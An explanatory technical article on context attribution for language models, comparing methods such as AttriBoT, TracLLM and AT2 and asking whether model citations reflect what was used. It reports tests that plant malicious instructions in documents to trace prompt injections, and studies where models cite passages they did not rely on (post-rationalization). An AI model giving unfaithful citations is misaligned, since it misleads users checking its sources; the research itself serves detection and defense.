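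The runs also differ in length. Liu and colleagues estimate that a forward run takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token it reads, so the number of tokens read is a reasonable measure of compute for any one model. Leave-one-out by sentence reads about a million tokens. ContextCite reads about 160,000, because each run keeps only half the sentences on average. Integrated gradients reads 500,000 and also needs backward runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that a backward run took roughly four times as long as a forward run in their timings.

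*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that leave-one-out took 192 seconds per response with Llama-3.1-8B on a server with four Nvidia A100 graphics cards. The test used documents of about 11,000 words and removed one 100-word passage at a time, which takes about 110 runs of the model. At that speed, 10,001 runs would take nearly five hours.

### Why memory can run out first

Memory is a stricter limit than speed, because a method that needs more memory than the graphics card has cannot run. During a forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs those activations again, so the software has to store them for every token at every layer or recompute them.

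Attention weights can take even more space, because each head has a weight for every pair of tokens. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which produce about 100 billion weights over 10,000 tokens. At two bytes each, these weights would take about 200 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for 8 billion model parameters. Doubling the context would quadruple the space the weights need. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention make long contexts possible by never storing all the weights, so an attribution method that needs them has to compute them again.

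*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) reports that a baseline method ran out of memory on long reasoning traces. Ablation methods mostly avoid this problem because they only need forward runs. Processing 32 shortened contexts at once saves time, but they all take up memory at the same time.

### Faster leave-one-out with AttriBoT

AttriBoT, developed by Liu and colleagues, approximates leave-one-out with four shortcuts. One is to store the attention keys and values from the full context and reuse them up to the point of the removal. This works because a language model's computation for a sentence depends only on that sentence and the text before it, so removing sentence 60 leaves the computation for the first 59 unchanged. The reuse saves almost all the computation when the last sentence is removed, none when the first is removed, and about half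 on average.

Another shortcut is to score paragraphs before sentences. If the 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs, AttriBoT removes each paragraph in turn and keeps, say, the two whose removal has the largest effect. It then uses only those two paragraphs as the context and removes each of their 20 sentences in turn. The model processes $10 \times 9{,}000 + 20 \times 1{,}900 = 128{,}000$ tokens for these removals, compared with 990,000 for exact leave-one-out.

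AttriBoT can also use a small proxy model, instead of the model that wrote the response, to compute the log-probabilities of the original response given each altered context. In the remaining shortcut, the proxy ranks all the sentences, and the large model then rescores the top ten in a context that contains nothing else.

The table gives the savings, calculated with Liu and colleagues' formulas, for the 100-sentence context and a response from a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured the accuracy on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B.

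| Shortcut | Reduction in computation | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing stored keys and values | 2× (1.6× in practice) | Nearly identical scores |
| Scoring ten paragraphs, then the sentences of two | 7.7× | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Proxy with 8 billion parameters | 8.8× | Correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores |
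| Proxy with 1 billion parameters | 70× | Correlation of 0.88 |
| 8-billion proxy as a filter, keeping ten sentences | 8.1× | Keeps 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores |

Filtering takes only slightly more computation than the proxy alone, and the final scores come from the large model. But the filter discarded 15% of the most important sentences before the large model could score them.

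AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, combines shortcuts to make attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response. At that speed, its agreement with human annotators on which sentences were important was only 10% lower than exact leave-one-out's. This agreement is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness. The tests also used fairly short contexts, averaging 1,200 to 4,100 tokens, because the researchers needed exact leave-one-out scores for comparison.

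Proxy scores can also mislead because they describe a different model. If the large model knows a fact from its training and the small one has to find it in the context, the proxy will overstate the passage's importance to the large model. High correlations on HotpotQA do not measure how often this happens on other tasks. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the proxy came from a different model family.

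### Searching long contexts with TracLLM

TracLLM looks for a fixed number of sources instead of scoring all of them. Suppose the user wants the five sentences that contributed most, from a context of about 100. The program repeatedly halves the context until it has more than five groups, in this case eight groups of 12 or 13 sentences. It scores the groups, keeps the five highest-scoring ones, halves those, and scores the ten new groups. It repeats this until only single sentences remain, which takes at most five rounds.

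The group scores are estimated Shapley values. For each of 20 random orders, the program adds the groups to the context one at a time and records how much each one raises the probability of the response. Five rounds take at most $20 \times (8 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) = 960$ runs, compared with 2,000 for estimating the values of all 100 sentences directly. The context also shrinks with each round, so the model reads a little over 2 million tokens instead of about 10 million.

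Averaging over orders can dilute the score of a sentence that matters only in combination with another. For example, "Bob is taller than Charlie" supports the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" only if "Alice is taller than Bob" is already in the context. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the gains for each group. In a test with five planted false documents, this raised precision, the share of the returned texts that were planted, from 0.78 to 0.90. TracLLM also repeats the search with two simpler scores, leave-one-out and the probability of the response when a group is the only context. It then gives each text the highest of its three scores.

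Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible text if the response appears exactly when all the texts in some set are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. The guarantee holds only if the user asks for at least as many texts as the set contains. The proof also assumes exact Shapley values, whereas the program estimates them.

They tested the method by inserting a malicious instruction five times into documents averaging 11,214 words. Each method had to pick five of the 100-word passages as responsible for the incorrect answer that followed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

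| Method | Precision | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone as the context | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 random subsets | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 9 |

Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy of the instruction left four others that kept the response probable. TracLLM matched the long Shapley computation in less than a quarter of the time. Giving the model one passage at a time worked equally well, because each copy of the instruction was enough to cause the response, and it was 100 times faster.

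Trying each passage alone fails when the response depends on several passages together. In another experiment, one planted text said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea." and a second told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, trying passages alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. A user could therefore try each passage alone first and run the longer search only if no single passage makes the response probable.

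TracLLM always returns the number of texts the user asked for, regardless of how many affected the response. If others may have affected it, the user can remove the texts TracLLM found and repeat the search until the response changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages.

### Learning which attention heads to use

AttriBoT and TracLLM still run the model many times for each response. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, moves nearly all of that work into a single training stage. It uses the attention weights the model already computes. Averaging these weights over all heads is unreliable because the heads do different things. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head gave high weights to those three numbers in the source article, while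 two others attended to seemingly unrelated text.

AT2 learns a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for head $h$ of layer $l$ and computes the score of source $i$ as a weighted sum:

$$\text{AT2}_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_i^{lh}$$

Here $a_i^{lh}$ is the total attention that the head gives to the tokens of source $i$, averaged over the response tokens. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to a random half of the tokens 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate most closely with the log-odds of the response.

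Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward runs. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward run, even if it requires recomputing the attention weights. At 32 runs per response, ContextCite would use 64,000 runs on 2,000 responses, so training is not worth the computation for someone who wants to check only a few hundred responses.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as a surrogate model fitted to many removals for each response, as measured by both the top-5 log-probability drop and the LDS. AT2 consistently beat gradient norm and averaged attention. In a separate test, *AttnTrace* (2025), which also traces responses through attention weights, reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

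The reduction in model runs grows when one question requires many attributions. Tang and colleagues, who trace an agent's statement back through earlier turns of a conversation, used 64 runs over the conversation for each ContextCite attribution and one for each attention-based attribution. Tracing ten turns would therefore take 640 runs with ContextCite and ten with attention.

AT2's coefficients transfer well between tasks. Coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, did about as well as coefficients learned from the task being tested, and those learned on tokens also worked for sentences. But each coefficient belongs to a particular attention head, so new coefficients must be learned for each model. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were in the middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B were spread more evenly.

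Kang and colleagues used a similar method to score image regions for four models that reason at length. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, scoring then took 0.024 seconds per ten output tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP, and the average LDS was about the same (0.72 against 0.71). However, random scores, whose rank correlation should average zero, reached an LDS of 0.31, so these values are hard to compare with those from other papers. The trained weights are also specific to one architecture and transfer less well to documents.

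Cohen-Wang and colleagues note two limits of AT2 that more training would not remove. AT2 adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent two sources that matter only together. Attention also helps the model assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, not just the one it picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to the evidence for both, so AT2 may attribute the word "cat" to text that favoured "dog".

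### Working with closed models

Integrated gradients, AttnLRP and AT2 all need access to the model's internals. For a commercial model, the options depend on what its interface returns. Providers can change this, and it can differ between models from the same company, so users should check the current documentation for the exact model.

Leave-one-out and ContextCite need the log-probability of a text that the user supplies. An interface that gives log-probabilities only for newly generated text is usually not enough, because the model may write something different when a sentence is removed from the context. It can be enough for short answers, such as a single letter in a multiple-choice test, because the original letter will often be among the alternatives the interface lists, even when the model now ranks another higher.

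If the interface returns only text, the user can only compare new responses with the original. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini in the test with Bob's favourite phrase, using BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that two texts share. BLEU works better for an attack that produces a fixed phrase than for a long answer. Leave-one-out on the 100-sentence context would take 100 new responses and send about a million tokens to the provider.

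Another option is to score the closed model's response with an open proxy model. This requires only the context and the response, and Liu and colleagues' tests with mismatched proxies suggest that the scores would still be useful. But the user would need the closed model's own probabilities to measure how much accuracy is lost. As a partial check, the user can delete the passage that the proxy ranks highest and ask the closed model again.

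The table lists the requirements of each method for the context of 10,000 tokens and 100 sentences.

| Method | Access needed | Runs of the model | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities of supplied text | 101 by sentence, 10,001 by token | Sentence or token |
| ContextCite | Log-probabilities of supplied text | About 32, each on half the context | Sentence |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Model weights | 50 forward and 50 backward | Token |
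| AttriBoT, paragraphs first | Log-probabilities of supplied text | 11 on nearly the full context, 21 on a fifth of it | Sentence |
| AttriBoT, proxy as a filter | Log-probabilities of supplied text and an open proxy model | 101 of the proxy, 11 of the large model | Sentence |
| Each source alone | Log-probabilities of supplied text, or text only | 100 on one sentence each | Sentence or passage |
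| TracLLM, Shapley search for five sources | Log-probabilities of supplied text, or text only | Up to 960 on shrinking contexts | Sentence or passage |
| AT2 | Model weights | Less than half of one, after about 64,000 for training | Token or sentence |
| Generating and comparing new responses | Text only | 100 new responses | Sentence |

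## Duplicated evidence and facts the model already knows

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and their faster versions score a passage by how much less probable the response becomes when the passage is removed. This fails when the response would be almost as probable without the passage, either because another passage contains the same information or because the model learned the fact in training. The passage then gets a low score even if the model used it. In the TracLLM test, for example, an attacker's instruction appeared five times and leave-one-out missed most of the copies.

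### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both state the answer to a question. The response has a log-probability of −5.0 with neither passage, −0.5 with either one and −0.4 with both. Removing either passage from the full context lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0.1. The scores add up to 0.2, although the passages together raise the log-probability by 4.6.

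The Shapley value averages each passage's contribution over the orders in which the passages could enter the context. A adds 4.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 2.3. B also scores 2.3, and the two scores add up to the full gain of 4.6.

A Shapley value of 2.3 does not reveal that the passages are duplicates, because other relationships between two passages can produce the same value:

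| Relationship | Neither | Either one | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both state the whole answer | −5.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Each states half of the answer | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| The answer requires both | −5.0 | −5.0 | −0.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Computing both scores distinguishes the cases. Leave-one-out is far below the Shapley value for duplicates and above it for passages that work only together.

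Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. If any one copy is enough and the others add nothing, each of $k$ copies scores $G/k$, an equal share of the gain $G$. ContextCite's scores shrink faster because a copy matters in one of its random subsets only if all the other copies are missing. Without the LASSO penalty, each copy would score about $G/2^{k-1}$. With five copies and a gain of 4.6, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.92 and a ContextCite score of about 0.29. A passage that appears once and has a minor effect of 0.5 would rank above all five in ContextCite.

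### How often long documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common duplicates are in long documents with charts and tables. Benchmarks for such documents usually mark one place where each fact appears. In 19.5% of the questions they examined from the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark, the fact also appeared elsewhere in the document, often because a sentence repeated a value from a chart. A language model did the labelling, and two people who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 30–33%. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they appeared for 14 of 26 questions.

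They then tested whether the models could still answer correctly after the marked place was removed. Each model saw six pages, always including a copy, with gray boxes over the removed lines. The one text-only model saw a placeholder instead. The table covers only questions the model answered correctly with nothing hidden.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked place hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
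|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Hiding the fact in one place suggested that 41% to 56% of these answers did not depend on it, but hiding every copy showed that they did. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose pages that contained a copy, so the table shows what happens when a fact is duplicated, not how often that happens. Some answers survived the second test because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

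ContextCite divided a duplicated fact's score among its copies, as the arithmetic implies. On the text-only model, with 128 random subsets, the marked block of text received about a third of the score it received when the fact had no copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much as a single unduplicated block, so the method had still detected the fact's influence.

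Yuan and colleagues propose removing all copies of a fact at once. In their automatic version, a model that reads images writes down the fact in the marked place, a search finds other places that may contain it, and the model checks each one. Hiding every confirmed place lowered survival from 76–86% to 32–38% on three models, while hiding all the copies in the labelled data lowered it to 20–24%. A simpler rule that hid every block containing the same key number or phrase lowered survival further, but it covered three times the area. The automatic version missed nearly half of the pages with copies.

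Even removing every copy shows only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model used. Sometimes the response's wording gives a clue. In an experiment in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B two sentences about a greeting in an invented country, one describing "touching elbows" and the other an "elbow-touch greeting". The model's answer used the wording of whichever sentence came first, and that sentence also got the higher score. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias. But the scores were computed from the log-probability of that exact answer, so the higher score may correctly reflect which sentence the model copied.

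### Shapley values for retrieved documents

A retrieval system often passes only five or ten documents to the model, so Shapley values are more practical for documents than for sentences or tokens. Nematov and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for 100 questions each from Natural Questions and the biomedical dataset BioASQ, with ten documents per question. They checked how well each method identified the documents whose joint removal made the original response least probable. The table gives the share of the most important pair of documents that each method found on Natural Questions.

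| Method | Runs per response | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Half of the documents for each question were relevant, so overlap between them probably explains much of leave-one-out's poor result. Approximate methods with 100 runs did as well as exact Shapley values, which took ten times as many. The exact values still missed a fifth to a quarter of the most important documents, because the two documents with the highest average contributions are not always the pair with the largest joint effect.

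In another test, a question required two documents, one naming an invented planet's most popular actor and the other giving her salary. Every method scored the salary document higher, and Nematov and colleagues concluded that the methods undervalue the first document. But in the example they print, the salary document also names the actor and describes her as one of the highest earners. A model could guess the answer from this document alone, so the document may deserve its higher score.

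Other researchers want document scores in order to pay publishers whose work appears in AI answers. Under leave-one-out, an article with a close copy would earn almost nothing, which makes duplicates a question of fairness. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) studies summaries of eight Amazon reviews, for which exact Shapley values require 255 summaries. Its method, Cluster Shapley, groups reviews with similar embeddings, computes a Shapley value for each group and divides it equally among the group's members. If the eight reviews form three groups, the method needs seven summaries. It reached a given accuracy with significantly fewer evaluations than sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP. But similar text can contain different facts. Two annual reports from the same company might use nearly identical sentences with different figures,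 and grouping them would give both credit for a figure that only one contains.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) scores documents without removing any. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of documents is the rating of its best document, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If three documents are rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for a point, all three split the first 0.3 equally and the top two split the remaining 0.6, so their scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

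On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values needed with six documents per question. Its overlap with human labels of relevant documents was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens for similar quality. MaxShapley uses fewer tokens because it measures something different, corroborative attribution, which is how well documents support an answer according to a language model. A document can therefore score highly even if the model that wrote the answer never used it.

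### When the model already knows the answer

If the model learned a fact in training, a passage stating it may barely raise the response's log-probability, whereas duplicated passages can together raise it a lot. Suppose the response has a log-probability of −0.3 without any context and −0.2 with a passage that states the answer. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give the passage a score of 0.1, the same as passage A's leave-one-out score in the earlier case.

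One extra run without any context can distinguish duplicated evidence from facts the model already knows. If the response becomes very improbable, as it did at −5.0, the context mattered, and low scores for individual passages suggest duplication. If the response stays probable, the model could have produced it from what it learned in training, or the question may have revealed the answer.

To test how attribution methods handle facts a model already knows, Trinh and colleagues controlled what the model had learned. For each cybersecurity question, they retrieved three passages from documents used to fine-tune the model and three from documents they had kept out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the most relevant passages and joined them into one document, recording where each part came from.

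Without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the models had learned much of the material. The study also included Qwen3 32B. On all three, it compared ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM, using four metrics:

- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) is the measure described earlier, which combines how well the top passages work alone with how much their removal hurts. It uses the model before fine-tuning.
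- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) measures whether a method ranks the passages in the same order before and after fine-tuning. It gives the most weight to the top of the ranking.
- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so a method needs to do well on both.
- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as learned in fine-tuning or available only in the context.

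Each table cell gives figures for Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, in that order. BCS and APS are averages over the top one, two and three passages.

| Method | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.21 / 0.40 / 0.32 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.40 / 0.36 |
| AttriBoT | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.35 |
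| TracLLM | 0.52 / 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.44 |

TracLLM was best at finding useful passages, but its rankings changed the most or nearly the most after fine-tuning. With six passages and the weighting that Trinh and colleagues used, two random rankings would have a CAC of about 0.31, so several methods' rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only slightly more than chance. Some of this disagreement may come from noise. Running each method twice on the same model would help measure that noise.

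Fine-tuning lowered the scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, as expected for methods that depend on the response's probability. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly because it does not use that probability.

No method could separate context from memory. Random guessing gives an SSP of 0.5, and the best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. The methods produce scores, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert them to labels. For AttriBoT, for example, they labelled a passage as coming from the context if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as known to the model otherwise. On both 8B models, the scores separated the passages no better than chance at any threshold.

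### Whether a low score is a mistake

Trinh and colleagues treat these results as failures. In their example, a passage states that a certain command works in version 1 of the pandas programming library. If the model already learned this in training, the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. They argue that attribution should measure whether the knowledge in a passage contributed to the answer, regardless of the effect of deleting its text.

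Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a low score correct in this case, because contributive attribution measures how much the text changed the model's output, and the text barely changed it.

By this standard, two of the four metrics penalise accurate scores. Fine-tuning makes some passages unnecessary, so a method that measures the effect of removal should rank them lower afterwards, which reduces its CAC. SSP has a similar problem because it uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model does not. The fine-tuned model needs none of the six passages for these questions, so the scores contain little information to distinguish the passages. An SSP near 0.5 is strong evidence that removal scores cannot identify where knowledge came from, but it does not show that they measure the effect of removal badly.

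A low score doesn't show that a passage is irrelevant or that the model ignored it. A developer shortening a prompt can still act on the score, as long as they test removals together, since deleting both copies of a duplicated passage would lose the answer. A reader who wants evidence for a claim needs a corroborative method. Neither the score nor a corroborative method shows whether the model relied on its memory or on the passage when both were available.

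### Comparing predictions with and without the context

PECoRe, which Gabriele Sarti and colleagues introduced in 2023 for machine translation, has the model predict each token of the response twice, once with the context and once without, while the earlier part of the response stays fixed. It then measures the difference between the two probability distributions, for instance with the KL divergence, and selects the tokens where the difference is large.

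Suppose a model translates "It was delicious" into French after a sentence about soup. "Soupe" is feminine, so the model gives "Elle" a probability of 0.8, "Il" 0.1 and "C'" 0.1. Without the sentence about soup, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.91, so PECoRe would probably select "Elle" as dependent on the context.

For each selected token, PECoRe then looks for the context words that caused the change. The foil in its contrastive explanation is the token the model would have preferred without the context, here "Il", so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. In the example, a good explanation would give "soup" a high score.

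MIRAGE, a 2024 method by Jirui Qi and colleagues, applies the same two steps to answers based on retrieved documents. It selects the answer tokens that depend on the context, scores how much each document token influenced them, and combines the scores into citations for the answer's sentences.

MIRAGE removes the whole context, including every copy of a fact, so duplicates do not hide a token's dependence on the documents. Its second step must still divide the attribution among the copies. If the model already knows a fact, its predictions barely change without the context, so MIRAGE has no basis for citing a document for it, even one that states the fact word for word.

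Like ContextCite, PECoRe keeps the earlier response fixed, which can hide some dependence on the context. It would probably not select "délicieuse" in the translation, because the model can infer the feminine ending from "Elle".

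## Do a model's own citations show what it used?

Most people who use AI assistants see citations, such as bracketed numbers that link sentences to retrieved passages, but never see attribution scores. Citations take no extra runs of the model, and commercial models that return only text can produce them. But a model writes its citations the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so a citation may not point to the passage that led to the sentence.

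### How systems produce citations

The simplest way to get citations is to number the retrieved passages and instruct the model to cite them. Developers can also fine-tune a model on well-cited answers. Other systems write the answer without citations, and a separate program then looks for a passage that matches each sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this last kind unfaithful by design, because the matching program has no information about how the model arrived at the answer. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.)

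A model can also write its own citations after it has written the answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, follows a four-step template in which it predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations.

### How researchers score citations

ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for cited answers, scores citations with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence. If an answer has four sentences and the cited passages support three of them, recall is 75%. If three of its five citations are relevant, precision is 60%. The citation F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is then 67%.

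An answer can score well even when its key fact has no citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat the question's subject, and none to "three months", the fact the user asked for.

A more basic limitation is that these scores only compare the answer with the passages. They therefore measure corroborative attribution and cannot detect whether the model used a passage.

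### Right passage, wrong reason

A model may already know a fact that a retrieved document also states. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had taken the fact from the document.

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and causally affected it. This is stricter than contributive attribution, which doesn't require support. In the clinical trial example, a citation to the sentence about withdrawals would be contributive but not faithful in this sense.

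### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, the model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then appended a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document. The phrases averaged two to four tokens and carried no information on their own. If the model then cited the altered document for the same phrase, it was probably matching words.

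| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Altered document cited for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of tests in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from tests designed to mislead the model and does not measure how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

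### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, because changing the context might alter citations even if the planted words have no effect. They ran the model on the same context without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which it still cited the passage.

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on whether an automatic checker found the final answer correct. Every model got the same five passages and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then took four consecutive words from a sentence that had a citation and inserted them into a passage that the sentence had not cited.

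In one case, the Qwen model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

The table gives the share of citations that moved to the altered passage. Three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

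| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

About one in seven of the original Qwen model's citations moved on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and about one in eleven on QAMPARI. The experiment found no improvement from reinforcement learning. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 percentage points worse than the original model. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. It also prevented the agents from searching, which they had been trained to do.

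The result is unsurprising, since this kind of reward doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to the training and penalizing citations that follow the planted words.

### Why the two rates differ

For relevant but uncited passages, Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57% and Khan and Bhuyan found 14% on the same question set. The control does not explain the gap, because its rate is always zero for these passages. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks the most probable token then repeats its original answer, in which the sentence did not cite the passage.

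Part of the gap comes from which tests each study counted. Khan and Bhuyan counted every test, even when the planted words did not reappear. If the tests that Wallat and colleagues left out count as failures to mislead the model, their 57% falls to between 36% and 40%.

The citation format may explain much of the remaining difference between the studies. Command R+ can attach several documents to one short phrase, so it could cite the altered document and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original. They also planted only four words of the sentence, whereas Wallat and colleagues planted the whole cited phrase. The models and prompts differed too, and neither study varied these factors one at a time. With random documents, both studies found similarly low rates, 12% for Command R+ and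 10.8% for Qwen on Natural Questions.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, Qwen's rate is 79% to 90%, but the rate without the planted words is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages for having been cited. Counting only citations attached to the sentence in question gives 11% to 20%, with a control rate close to zero. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to the original phrase, so this problem does not necessarily affect their 55%.

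Neither study proves that the citations that moved were post-rationalized. The altered passage contains some of the answer's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but did not check individual cases. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. If the model answers from memory and cites the best-matching passage both times, the citation does not move.

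### Changing the fact instead of the citation

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the passages. They found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it with a false one in every passage. If 1982 is changed to 2010, for example, a model that answers "2010" used the passages, and one that still answers "1982" relied on its memory.

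On questions from ASQA, a dataset in which answers combine several passages, larger Qwen2.5 models answered from memory more often, from 1.2% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B did so 15.7% of the time. The four largest models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. The editing had removed the original value from every passage, so these citations pointed to text that gave a different value.

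These rates depend on how far the false year is from the true one. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. Some models may therefore have processed the passage and rejected an implausible date. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer showed this explicitly by giving both the passage's value and the one from memory and stating that the source seemed wrong.

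Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could identify which answers came from memory, and it did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees. But no passage agreed with the remembered answers in this test, so a reliable checker should have detected the contradiction. The result mainly shows that the checkers missed altered numbers. Their explanation does apply to unedited passages, where the remembered and cited values are the same and even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

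Attribution methods did only somewhat better. Leave-one-out averaged an AUC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance) across the models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The best methods averaged 0.79. They compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact token in dispute, much like the first step of PECoRe.

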